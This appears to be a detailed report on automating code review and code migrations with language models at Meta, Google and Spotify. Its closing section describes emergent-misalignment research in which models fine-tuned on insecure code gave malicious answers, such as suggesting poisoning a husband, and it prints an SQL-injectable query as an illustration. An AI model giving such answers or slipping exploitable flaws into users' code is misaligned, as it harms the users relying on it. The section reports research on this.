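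Meta merges some AI-written changes into its shared codebase without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can skip that review. Many of them come from RACER, an AI tool that follows prepared prompts for jobs such as fixing lint warnings and removing dead code. Each prompt first needs a record of merged changes with no production incidents and few reverts over 60 days. Every change it produces must then pass fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and a review by a language model. Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

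RADAR has merged 331,720 changes. Adams and colleagues report that these changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. They also had experts examine the incidents, and the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

This is strong evidence that a large company can merge many changes unread without an obvious rise in failures, but it doesn't give the error rate of AI-written lint fixes. The total also includes some changes written by people and mechanical rewrites that involve no language model. RADAR deliberately selects low-risk changes, which should need fewer reverts whoever reviews them. Without the absolute rates, nobody outside Meta can calculate how many bad changes per thousand were merged.

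The revert comparison may also make RADAR look better than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate RADAR's revert rate over all 535,290 changes it reviewed, including those it didn't approve. If none of the unapproved changes were merged, RADAR's revert rate per merged change would be just over half that of other changes, instead of a third.

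## Carrying out a reviewer's comment

Unlike a failed build, a reviewer's comment may not require a change. Suppose a reviewer writes "should an order of exactly 50 ship free?" beside the line `if order.total > 50:`. The author might change `>` to `>=`, or reply that the policy is "over 50" and leave the line alone. Both versions compile, and either could be right.

Reviewers also leave out what they expect the author to know. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Python testing tool, where the code used a loop to list the Python versions from 3.7 to 3.10. The reviewer wanted the versions written out, "unless we can pull them out of the autoupdated CI config?", and suggested testing 3.11 too. The author wrote out five versions. A model's edit that read them from the configuration instead might have followed the comment just as well, but exact match would count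 it as wrong.

The researchers tested 72 open models on 900 comments from 199 projects. The best, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reproduced the author's edit 50.3% of the time, and a model a fifth of its size scored less than four points lower. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about each comment, such as which lines the reviewer wanted to change. Llama failed at least one question for 76.5% of the edits it got wrong, which suggests that it often misunderstood the comment. But it also failed at least one for 49% of the edits it got right. The questions were strict, since a model had to choose the right answer with the options in every possible order. The researchers also suspect that Llama had memorised some of the edits from public code.

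These comments were unusually clear because the researchers kept only 13% of the examples they sampled. They rejected some for being too easy, such as formatting requests, and others because the comment was unclear, asked for no change, or had no effect on what the author did. In an experiment in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), a model with 6.7 billion parameters matched the reference edit more often when the wording of the comments was improved.

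### Google's comment resolver

Google Research's 2023 system used a DIDACT model, which had already trained on many programming activities, and trained it further on reviewers' comments and the edits that authors made in response. Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, explain how it works. A program inserts the reviewer's comment into the file as if it were an ordinary code comment, and the model writes a diff. For the shipping example, the input would look roughly like this:

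```
def shipping_cost(order):
    # should an order of exactly 50 ship free?
    if order.total > 50:
        return 0
```

Fine-tuning the model only on resolving comments improved it, although the team later added some related tasks, such as filling in missing code. The number of comments it resolved correctly rose by more than 20% when the team kept only training examples in which the author had immediately replied "Done". This filter removes disputes and misunderstandings from the data, but without examples of authors disagreeing, the model probably also learns that every comment calls for an edit.

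The model gives each edit a probability, and the team chose a threshold at which 50% of the edits were correct on past reviews. Google reported that the model then "addresses 52% of comments". This probably means that 52% of comments received an edit and about 26% received a correct one, since resolving 52% correctly at 50% precision would take more edits than there were comments. An edit counted as correct only if it matched the author's own, so some of the others may have been acceptable too. In real use, authors applied 40% to 50% of the edits they previewed.

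The 2024 paper has later figures. In the second version of the tool, reviewers see the suggested edit while they are still typing the comment, and can reject it before the author sees it. The table shows what happened to every 100 comments:

| Stage | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model produced a confident edit | 34.3 | 49.0 |
| Reviewer let it through | no such step | about 31 |
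| Author previewed it | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Author applied it | 4.9 | 7.5 |

(The paper prints 33.1 for the reviewer's step, but its percentages for the steps before and after imply about 31.)

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that by June 2024, more than 8% of code review comments were being addressed with AI help. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI now generates three quarters of the company's new code, which developers then review. The second figure doesn't measure how many review comments a model resolves.

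### Why 50% is enough for a suggestion

A suggested edit is worth reading if the time it saves when it is right outweighs the time spent reading all the wrong ones. If reading an edit takes t minutes and a correct one saves s minutes of work, reading pays off on average when

precision > t / s.

When an author takes half a minute to read a suggested edit and three minutes to write one, the suggestions save time even if only one in five is right.

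Google's team therefore lowered its target as people did more of the checking. The team started at 70%, but early users found this too cautious. At 50%, the tool offered more edits and users were just as satisfied. Once reviewers could reject edits first, the team lowered the target to 40%.

If nobody read the edits, the 2023 model would turn 1,000 comments into about 260 correct edits and 260 that differed from what the author would have written. If a review takes two minutes and catches 60% of errors, as in the earlier example, skipping it at this error rate would save time only if each wrong edit took less than about seven minutes in total to deal with. A higher confidence threshold would help, but in the earlier calibration experiments, confidence scores were less reliable for reviewers' comments than for ordinary bug fixes.

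For simple comments, a partly correct edit may not even help a programmer. *Intention is All You Need* (2025) argues that working directly from the comment might be better, and treats exact match as the main measure for full automation.

Some of the Google model's bad edits would also have passed a compiler. It sometimes responded to a comment by adding a note to do the work later, or by deleting the code that the reviewer had commented on. The team wrote filters to block both, as well as edits more than five lines from the comment. The deletion filter also blocks some correct edits, because reviewers sometimes want the code deleted.

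In the second version, the label "Reviewed" is poor evidence that anyone checked the edit carefully, because an edit reaches the author with that label even if the reviewer does nothing. Reviewers let through about 64 of every 100 edits. If only 40 of those 100 matched what the author would have written, as on past reviews, then at least 24 of the 64 did not, though some of the 24 may have been good alternatives.

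### How Meta trained MetaMateCR

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaMateCR, a similar system at Meta. The paper compares GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, with two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B.

For the first version, SmallLSFT, the researchers continued the model's general training on Meta's internal code. They then randomly sampled 5,000 comments, each paired with the patch an engineer had written in response, leaving out changes that had failed a build, a linter or a test. Two experts checked whether each comment called for a code change, whether it was clear, and whether the patch did what the reviewer wanted. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the 2,900 pairs that passed.

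The second version, LargeLSFT, used far more data. An average of seven contract workers at a time spent 14 weeks expanding the human-labelled set to 18,000 pairs. The team then used 7,500 of these to train an 8-billion-parameter model to recognise good pairs. In less than a day, this model selected another 46,000, bringing the total to 64,000. In a test on 700 labelled pairs, 88% of those the model accepted were good. If that rate held for the 46,000, about 5,500 bad pairs entered the training data. The team expected the extra data to make up for a slight drop in quality.

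They tested all three models on 206 other pairs that senior engineers had checked:

| Model | Exact match | Patch could be applied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 97.6% |
| SmallLSFT | 63.1% | 97.1% |
| LargeLSFT | 68.0% | 99.5% |

For an exact match, the whole file had to be identical to the engineer's version. According to the paper's methods section, the last column counts any patch that the model produced and the system applied, so it doesn't measure correctness. The introduction, however, describes this measure as including builds, linters and tests.

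### Why 68% became 19.7%

In production, MetaMateCR handles comments in four programming languages across two of Meta's largest codebases. Each comment goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o judges whether the comment is *actionable*, meaning that it calls for a code change.
2. The fine-tuned model writes a patch.
3. The system builds the patched code and runs linters and relevant tests.
4. The author sees the patch if it passes all of these checks, or if the reviewer approves it.
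5. The author applies the patch or ignores it.

With LargeLSFT, authors applied a patch for 19.75% of actionable comments, and they applied 28.74% of the patches they were shown. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that about 69% of actionable comments led to a visible patch. Out of every 100 actionable comments, about 31 led to no visible patch, 49 led to a visible patch with no recorded use, and 20 led to a patch that the author applied.

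Part of the gap comes from the comments. The benchmark contains only clear comments with patches that resolve them. In production, GPT-4o filters for actionable comments. In a test on 240 comments, only 81% of those it classified as actionable really were, and no patch would have been right for the rest.

Tracking also misses some patches. Authors often copy a suggestion into their editor instead of clicking the button, so the system searches the finished change for the same text at the same line numbers. If the author renames a variable or moves the code, the system counts the patch as discarded. Other authors may have made the fix themselves before they noticed the suggestion, or preferred another solution.

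It is hard to say how much these reasons explain. If 81 of every 100 comments really called for a change, and LargeLSFT did as well on them as on the benchmark, it would write about 55 patches identical to what the engineer would have written. The system recorded only 20 as applied. Either authors leave many good patches unused or untracked, or the model does much worse on everyday comments than on the benchmark. The published rates fit both explanations. The difference matters for unreviewed use, because the tool is more accurate than it looks under the first explanation, while even 68% overestimates its everyday accuracy under the second.

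The improvement from SmallLSFT to LargeLSFT also came mostly from more comments having a patch that authors could see. The share of actionable comments with an applied patch rose from 16.1% to 19.7%, but the share of visible patches that authors applied rose only from 27.6% to 28.7%, which could be chance. These rates imply that the share of comments with a visible patch rose from about 59% to 69%, so the larger dataset seems to have helped more patches pass the checks without making authors much more likely to apply the ones they saw. Maddila and colleagues suspect that a similar number of changes had patches to show with both models, which is hard to reconcile with these rates.

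### What beating GPT-4o proves

The paper gives two figures for LargeLSFT's gain over GPT-4o in production. The abstract reports 9.2 percentage points, while the introduction reports 6.6, with authors accepting 13% of GPT-4o's patches. The production table lists GPT-4o's acceptance rate as 10.5%, so 9.2 is the figure that fits the data.

That comparison wasn't randomised. GPT-4o's rate comes from the test group of a trial in November and December 2024, and LargeLSFT's from a rollout to all engineers in February 2025. Some of the gain could come from differences in the work people were doing or in how used to the tool they were.

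The benchmark is small. LargeLSFT matched the engineer's file in 140 cases and GPT-4o in 122, a difference of nine percentage points. If the scores were independent, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. The real margin is probably narrower because all the models were tested on the same comments, so LargeLSFT was probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. SmallLSFT was only eight cases ahead of GPT-4o.

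Some of the lead may also reflect Meta's house style. In one example, a reviewer asked the author to check whether a dictionary had a certain key and to set a value if it didn't. GPT-4o's patch worked but would fail exact match because it used an old PHP function. SmallLSFT used the equivalent in Hack, Meta's own language derived from PHP, and LargeLSFT did both steps with a short operator that Meta's engineers prefer. Matching house style is a real advantage for a company that cares about consistency, but a nine-point gain in exact match could be a much smaller reduction in bugs. GPT-4o also had no examples in its prompt, and a few lines on Meta's conventions might have closed some of the gap.

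Learning to produce the right output format can also make fine-tuning look more impressive than it is. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026), fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy on security verdicts from 4.8% to 96.6%. But before fine-tuning, the model had rarely stated its verdict in the required format. A more lenient program found a verdict in 150 of its 355 answers, and 148 of those were right. Learning the format doesn't explain Meta's result, because GPT-4o's patches could already be applied almost every time.

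A more serious gap is that the benchmark results don't include Llama 70B before its training on Meta's data, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning added or how much came from the earlier training on internal code. LargeLSFT could also take 128,000 tokens of input and SmallLSFT only 16,000, so they differed in more than the number of training pairs.

Maddila and colleagues tested no general model newer than GPT-4o, which was a leading model in 2024 but is far behind the general models of late 2026. As in the FORM comparison, a current agent could learn the local conventions by reading the codebase. The study is good evidence that a company could beat a strong general model of the time with an open model trained on its own reviews, but weak evidence that the same training would be worthwhile now.

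### Who spends time on the checking

Before the rollout, Meta tested MetaMateCR in two randomised trials, both with GPT-4o, to make sure that the patches didn't slow down code review. In the first trial, where reviewers saw the patches generated from their own comments, changes spent 5.5% longer in review than in the control group, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. The slowdown grew with the number of patches shown and occurred even when reviewers neither approved nor rejected them. Reviewers said they felt they had to check any patch before they could accept the change.

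For the second trial, the team collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen but left them visible to the author. The increases fell to 0.4% and 1.2%, neither statistically significant. But the p-value for the second figure implies a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a slowdown as large as the one in the first trial. Given the explanation from the interviews, the change still probably worked. Authors applied 10.5% of the patches for actionable comments, compared with 10.7% in the first trial, so the reviewers' extra work had made almost no difference to that rate. That work may have caught some mistakes, but the trials didn't measure this.

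The second trial also found no time savings. Changes took 0.3% longer from publishing to closing with the tool, and any saving was probably under 1%. GPT-4o's patches resolved only about one actionable comment in ten, so a large saving would have been surprising. The fine-tuned models resolved more, but the team rolled them out without a control group.

Because reviewers don't see the patches, code authors have to check them. With LargeLSFT, code authors applied 28.7% of the patches they saw. If they read every patch and each takes half a minute, they spend about 1.7 minutes reading for each patch they apply. That may still be worthwhile, but it limits how much time an unreliable model can save. Even a model that was right 99% of the time would save little more if people still had to read every patch to find the 1% that were wrong.

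Google instead had reviewers check the edits first, and found that reviewers reworded their comments to get the edit they wanted. This also makes the comments clearer for the code's author, and reviewers can sometimes stop typing once the right edit appears. Frömmgen and colleagues report that authors accepted more edits as a result, but not how long reviewers spent on the edits. Meta's first trial suggests that this time could be significant. Chandra and Tabachnyk describe a more general problem at Google, where the code's author increasingly becomes a reviewer. The company usually manages this by setting targets for the acceptance rate.

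### A case where fine-tuning made edits worse

Begolli, Aksoy and Neider (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*, had less success with industrial C# code. They fine-tuned CodeReviewer, an older model built for code review in several programming languages, on 15,973 C# edits. Of these, 2,125 came from Lovion, a company that makes infrastructure management software, and the rest from a public dataset.

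The training made the model better at predicting whether a change needed a comment, but worse at making the edit. Its exact-match score fell below that of the original multilingual model. Begolli and colleagues think this is probably because the C# data was smaller and less varied than the original training data. Errors in the machine translation of Lovion reviewers' German comments may also have done some harm.

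Meta's SmallLSFT did well with only 2,900 pairs, so a small dataset doesn't always lead to a poor result. But Meta started with a much larger model, had already trained it on the company's code, and had experts check every pair. Begolli and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their two larger models on edits, so their study provides little evidence of how larger models would have done with that training. It shows that a team can't assume fine-tuning on its own language will help, and has to test the model against the version it started with, a comparison missing from Meta's benchmark.

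### Whether the edit settled the comment

An edit may leave the reviewer's concern unresolved even after the author applies it. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a reviewer who notices that `parse_quantity('-3')` returns −3, although the function should reject every quantity that isn't positive. If an edit makes the function reject only negative numbers, it fixes the reviewer's example, but the function still accepts zero. A later edit may fix that too, but a change to a helper function may bring the problem back after the discussion has closed.

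Alenezi built 441 cases like this from short Python programs. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once the commented line had changed wrongly passed 72.9% of the versions in which the problem remained. Tests written from the comment alone did much better but still missed the problem about 13% of the time, as judged by separate tests that Alenezi wrote. The programs are artificial, so these rates don't show how often this happens in real reviews.

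They can still give a rough idea of what such tests might add. Suppose 68% of a model's edits are correct, as on Meta's benchmark, and the tests pass all of those and 13% of the wrong ones. About 6% of the edits that passed would then be wrong. That is much better than 32%, but still means about 60 wrong edits for every thousand merged. The real share of wrong edits could be lower, because exact match probably underestimates how many edits are correct, but tests written from a vague comment may miss more.

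Meta's system for merging changes without human review would exclude many edits of this kind. Adams and colleagues explain that the language model reviewing each change can approve it only if every part is on a list of safe types, such as removing dead code, adding log messages or refactoring without changing behaviour. The list includes extra defensive checks, so a simple null check might qualify. Changing `>` to `>=` in the shipping rule fits none of the types, even though it adds only one character and may be what the reviewer wanted.

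## Changing 32-bit identifiers to 64-bit at Google

A *migration* makes the same kind of change throughout a codebase, often in thousands of files. It looks easier to automate than resolving a reviewer's comment, because the instruction stays the same and most of the edits are small. Review also takes a lot of work, since somebody has to read thousands of nearly identical edits. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used a model for one such migration.

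Google's advertising systems use numbers to identify users, merchants and campaigns. Many of these IDs were 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) gives a second account of the project to change them to 64-bit. According to the paper, the project involved dozens of ID types and tens of thousands of places in the code, and Google expected it to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand. An earlier manual migration of a single ID had taken about two years.

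### The toy shop example

Ziftci and colleagues explain the task with an online toy shop. Each toy has a field called `toy_id`, and the migration changes its type from `int32` to `int64`. That is a one-word edit, but other code then has to change too. Here are four of the affected lines, in Java:

```
A   final int toyId = toy.getToyId();
B   return firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);
C   .setToyId(-5)                              (in a test)
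D   final int randomId = R.nextInt(0, 100);    (in a test)
```

Line A no longer compiles, for the same reason as the order total in cents in the earlier example, and the compiler reports the error at that line.

Line B is more dangerous. The shop uses the first bit of each ID to record whether the toy was made after 2024. That bit is 31 places from the last in a 32-bit number and 63 places from it in a 64-bit number, so the 31 must become 63. The old line would still compile, because `firstBitIsOne` already accepts 64-bit numbers, but it would check the wrong bit, and the website could show the wrong badge on a toy.

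The tests in lines C and D would still pass unchanged. But their IDs fit in 32 bits, so they would also pass if some forgotten code still cut every ID down to 32 bits. To catch that, they need values such as 1,230,000,000,000. The model therefore has to update the tests that will check its own work, and if it leaves the small values in place, its other mistakes are more likely to go undetected.

### From one field to a list of edits

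Google's system runs every night until there is nothing left to migrate. It starts with the ID field and uses Kythe, an index of the company's code, to find every direct reference to that field. It then finds references to those references, and so on, up to five steps away. This search collects many lines that don't need to change, and it can still miss something more than five steps away.

Simple rules then sort the locations into four groups. Some certainly need to change, such as a test ID that fits in 32 bits. Some are certainly irrelevant, such as the line that names a method. Others refer to the ID and may or may not need to change. The fourth group is everything else, which developers look at themselves.

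The model receives the locations in the first and third groups, along with the whole file. The prompt is a plain-English instruction to make the ID a `long`, update the references and put large values in the tests. Comments in the file mark the suggested lines, but the model can edit others. It can therefore start from a line that uses a test ID and work back to line D, where the value comes from.

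The team set the model's temperature to zero, but its output still varied between runs. The system makes three attempts at each file and picks one of the successful ones at random. It then runs six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changes more than white space.
3. The new file parses, and its syntax tree (the structure that a parser extracts from code) differs from the original.
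4. The model, shown the file before and after, agrees that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The tests pass.

If a file fails any check, the system discards the edit and a developer makes the change by hand. The second, third and fourth checks mostly detect pointless edits, and none of them detects what the model missed. The build would catch line A, but only a good test would catch the 31 in line B.

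After an edit passed all six checks, a developer inspected it and corrected it where necessary. The owners of the code then had to approve it before it could enter the codebase. The project involved 306 reviewers in 149 teams.

### A model trained on other tasks

The model was a version of Gemini that Google had fine-tuned with DIDACT on its internal code and on many software tasks, such as resolving reviewers' comments, renaming variables and repairing builds. The tasks did not include this migration, for which the team only wrote prompts.

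The project shows that a broadly trained model can do a repetitive job when it has a good prompt and other programs find the locations and check the results. This isn't evidence that narrow fine-tuning works. The team didn't compare the model with an untuned one, so it is also unclear how much the broad training helped.

The project suggests a practical limit to narrow training. A code editor uses its merging model for as long as people use the product, but a migration ends. A team has few examples to train on at the start, and by the time it has hundreds, much of the work may be done. A prompt is also easier to replace than a fine-tuned model, and Google reused most of the system for other migrations.

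Broad training also has gaps. The model was trained on too little Dart, a programming language that some of Google's applications use, and it made a smaller share of the edits for IDs that appeared often in Dart code.

### Who wrote the changes

Over twelve months, three developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs in 595 code changes:

| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36.0% |
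| The model, then people edited it | 229 | 38.5% |
| People alone | 152 | 25.5% |

The model started 443 changes, and people edited 52% of them, although the model's edits had already passed the automatic checks. The share of individual files that needed editing could be lower, because the changes averaged between three and four files and one bad file is enough for a whole change to count as edited. If each file had the same independent chance of needing an edit, people would still have to edit roughly 200 of every thousand files.

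Some of those edits only corrected harmless mistakes. Nikolov and colleagues say that in most cases people had to revert a change by the model that was wrong or unnecessary.

Ziftci and colleagues also attribute 69.5% of the 93,574 edited characters to the model. They measured the model's work as the difference between the original file and the model's version, and the developer's work as the difference between the model's version and the final one. The 69.5% is therefore not the share of the final code that the model wrote. If the model added 100 useless characters and a developer deleted them, each would be credited with 100 edited characters. Two of the 39 IDs account for half of all the edited characters, so the overall figure depends heavily on how well those two went.

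The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration takes, but nobody timed the work and there was no control group. Their feedback had helped improve the system, which could have made their estimate more favourable. Even if the estimate is right, some of the saving probably came from the better search and automatic testing, which the developers also praised and which would have helped people who made every edit by hand.

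### Wasted effort and silent mistakes

Most of the failures in the study wasted time but were unlikely to break anything. The model sometimes split one line of code into several, or added the comment `toyId` beside a number. The second and third checks should reject a file if nothing else changed. Sometimes the model made irrelevant edits. Some files were too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, though newer versions of Gemini can read much longer files.

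The system also rejected some good edits. When a team's tests were already failing for another reason, the model's edit failed the last check too, and the developers had to ask the team to fix the tests first. Other tests compared the program's output with a stored copy, which someone had to regenerate with a special tool. These failures lowered coverage and made more work for people but didn't add mistakes to the codebase.

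A missed location is harder to notice. If the search stops too early or the model leaves the 31 alone, the old code stays as it was, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see it. Google relied on the teams' tests to catch such omissions, and for the two largest migrations it also released the changes slowly and watched for problems. Ziftci and colleagues don't report how many faults appeared after the changes were merged, so we can't calculate an error rate for the finished migrations.

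### Google's other migrations

Google used the same tools to move old tests from version 3 of JUnit, a Java testing library, to version 4. Nikolov and colleagues report that the company converted 5,359 files in three months, and that about 87% of the model's code was committed unchanged. That is a share of the code, so it doesn't show how many files needed no human edits. People still reviewed the changes, and this was the slowest part. The team limited how many changes it produced each week so reviewers could keep up.

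A second migration replaces Joda, an older Java library for dates and times, with the standard one. Senior engineers estimate that the tools cut the time needed to migrate small groups of files by 89%. Many Joda types have a direct replacement, but `Interval` doesn't. A Joda interval includes its start time but not its end time, and the prompt has an instruction to preserve this. If the model included the end time, the code would still compile and would go wrong only at the exact end of an interval.

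The third removes leftover code from finished experiments. Google tests new features by putting them behind a *flag*, a setting that turns them on or off. Once the setting is permanent, half of the code behind it is dead. Google already had a rule-based tool for cleaning up C++ code, but it missed some cases. The model was good at removing dead code from the product but had more trouble with the tests. It has to delete tests of behaviour that no longer exists, and some tests check several flags at once. Because some tests should be deleted, a filter against deleted tests, like the one Google is adding to FlowAgent, would be hard to use here.

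### Having the model write a program

Instead of editing each file, a model can write a small program that makes the edits. People review the program once and then run it on the whole codebase. For line A, a rule in Comby, a language for rewriting code, might look like this:

```
match:    int :[name] = :[toy].getToyId()
rewrite:  long :[name] = :[toy].getToyId()
```

The parts in square brackets stand for whatever text appears there. The rule does the same thing every time, never adds a stray comment, and takes almost no compute to run. But it doesn't change the 31 in line B or the test value in line D. Someone has to think of those cases and write rules for them.

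*Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (Cummins, Seeker et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on 16 small Python tasks, such as simplifying `x + 0` to `x`. The largest Llama 3.1 model was given ten examples of each task, then either rewrote new code directly or wrote a program to do so, which it could test and correct using the examples. Direct rewriting gave the expected result 60% of the time, and the programs did 95% of the time. The programs missed about 1% of the places that needed a change, while direct rewriting missed almost none.

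The programs averaged 34 lines, so a person could read one in a few minutes. Smaller Llama models needed more attempts, but their final programs worked about as well. The test is limited because the code samples averaged only 11 lines, any alternative to the expected output counted as wrong, and current models are probably much better at direct rewriting.

Real edits are much harder to turn into rules. In *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 one real code change at a time, asked for rules that would reproduce it, and ran those rules on the same code. Depending on the dataset and the rule language, 68% to 100% of the rules could run, but only 12% to 68% of those that ran successfully reproduced the developer's edit. Few of the edits that differed from the developer's were valid alternatives. On two sets of bugs with tests, at most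 18% of these non-matching edits passed.

Some of the rules were too specific to work anywhere else, and others were so general that they could change unrelated code. One example often doesn't show how widely a change should apply, so Allain and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved.

Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, tested whether such programs work in more than one project. A change to a library can break every project that uses it, so one program might repair them all. They had coding agents write repair programs for 157 updates that had broken Java projects. The best setup repaired 66. The headline success rate of 78.6% is based only on the 84 cases in which the agent wrote a valid program that compiled.

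They then ran 16 of the successful programs on 129 other projects that the same updates had broken, and repaired 43. In 72 of the 86 failures, the program found nothing to change because the project used the library in a way that the agent hadn't seen. In the other 14, the program changed too much. For example, one program correctly renamed a group of labels from the updated library, but also renamed a similar label from another library, which caused a new compiler error. All 86 failures were easy to detect because the projects still didn't build.

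In *SPELL*, Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues (2026) had models write scripts that replace one Python library with another, and tried them on 18 real projects. Ten projects kept all their passing tests, five kept 83% to 96%, and the other three lost nearly all of theirs. In one of those three, 16 rewrites took the number of passing tests from 2,499 to zero. A failure that large is easy to catch before merging, but a smaller one could be more dangerous if no test covered the broken behaviour.

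### Scattered and repeated mistakes

Editing file by file also leaves many migrations incomplete. *What a diff makes* (Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin, 2025) used models to update a disease simulator after a library it depends on changed. A single run identified 65% of the required changes, and several runs together identified 80%. The models got 47% of the changes exactly right. The tasks in these studies differ too much for the percentages to show which approach is more accurate, but the two approaches fail in different ways.

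A model that edits each file separately makes scattered mistakes. It might handle a pattern correctly in 99 files and add something strange in the next, so a reviewer has to look for each mistake separately. A program that makes the edits repeats its mistakes wherever the same pattern occurs. These are easier to find, since a reviewer who spots one can search for the rest, and correcting the program fixes them all. But a mistake that nobody notices affects many more places.

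Reading the program doesn't show which cases it has missed, either. A reviewer could confirm that the Comby rule above is correct without learning that line B exists. A team would still need to search the codebase for references the program didn't change.

Some edits are also hard to express as rules. In one of Google's examples, the model changed an ID in a test and then updated the same number inside a database query stored as a string. The rule language that Ramos and colleagues used can't edit inside strings. Ziftci and colleagues chose a model because thousands of developers had written the code in too many ways to cover with rules. A team could still use rules for the common patterns and a model for the rest, so people would have fewer individual edits to review.

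### Migrations without file-by-file review

The largest migrations with little human review rely mainly on fixed programs. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google prepared its software to run on Arm processors as well as older x86 ones. A system for applying scripted changes produced 31,984 of the 38,156 commits. Most were tiny; one script, for example, added a single line to projects' settings so that their tests and releases would also cover Arm.

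At first, code owners could refuse these changes, and about 5% did. That share later fell to 0.6%. In the final phase, Google approved the changes centrally, so code owners no longer had to review each one.

Another program then moved the applications to Arm gradually and monitored them for crashes and other errors. If an application had problems, the program stopped it from using Arm and reported a bug. Google had to roll back 1.8% of the applications in one release system during early testing and less than 0.8% in the final phase. Google could tolerate that rate more easily because the applications were monitored and the changes were easy to reverse.

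Google also built an AI agent for the problems that scripts couldn't handle. The researchers tested it by undoing each of 245 past commits and asking it to repair the resulting build or test failure. It succeeded 30% of the time. Scripts had already handled most of the easy problems, which partly explains the low rate.

Spotify makes a similar distinction. *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no human involved. Splunk's *Beyond the Music* explains that Spotify's engineers write a script for each migration, and the system can merge the changes automatically if the tests pass. Upgrading an internal framework this way took less than seven days, compared with 200 before.

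For more complex changes, Spotify uses a coding agent called Honk. *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that Spotify had merged just over 1,500 AI-generated changes. By March 2026, Spotify was merging 1,000 of Honk's changes every ten days, and reviewing them had become the bottleneck (InfoQ, 2026). Spotify's proposals include letting the person who runs a migration approve its changes. It is also considering merging some of Honk's work automatically, starting with documentation, where a mistake can mislead a reader without breaking the program.

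## Training on insecure code and its effects elsewhere

Fine-tuning can change how a model handles requests unrelated to its training data. In the repair experiment, training on small fixes cut a model's score on general programming problems almost in half. In a 2025 experiment, models trained to write insecure code, meaning code that attackers can exploit, began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

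Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned when it acts against the values its developers meant it to follow.

### The experiment and its controls

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team collected 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. To illustrate, an answer of this kind might look up a customer's orders like this:

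```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

The line works for most names, but someone who types database commands into the name field could read other customers' orders.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on insecure code, then asked them questions unrelated to code. One of the others was the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. When a user complained about a husband, one model suggested poisoning him. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

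The model trained on insecure code still declined to give a recipe for napalm, so the training hadn't simply removed its refusals. Models that the team had fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than this model did.

The effect didn't appear in control models trained on secure code, or in those trained on the insecure answers with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers in the two insecure datasets were identical. The effect therefore seems to depend on giving flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it, and not on the code alone.

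### Competing explanations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and proposed that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned to imitate. A model's original training data includes plenty of speech by criminals and cynics. Imitating such a character makes the model more likely to write bad code, which the training rewards, but also more likely to give other bad answers.

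Researchers studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components. One component was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made GPT-4o that had not been fine-tuned give misaligned answers, and reducing it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

Giordani argues instead that the fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. Giordani compared the probability that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B assigned to a harmful answer. It was fairly high for both the version without safety training and the version trained on insecure code, and much lower for the normal version. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reached a similar view after repeating the experiment on GPT-4o.

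One of OpenAI's results doesn't fit this explanation well. The researchers also used insecure code to train a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score rose from 7% to 32%, even though it had little safety training to lose. But this version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and the insecure code could have eroded that.

Neither explanation shows why the model doesn't just learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) found that general misalignment fits the training data better than the narrow behaviour does. A model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but this required adding a penalty to the training.

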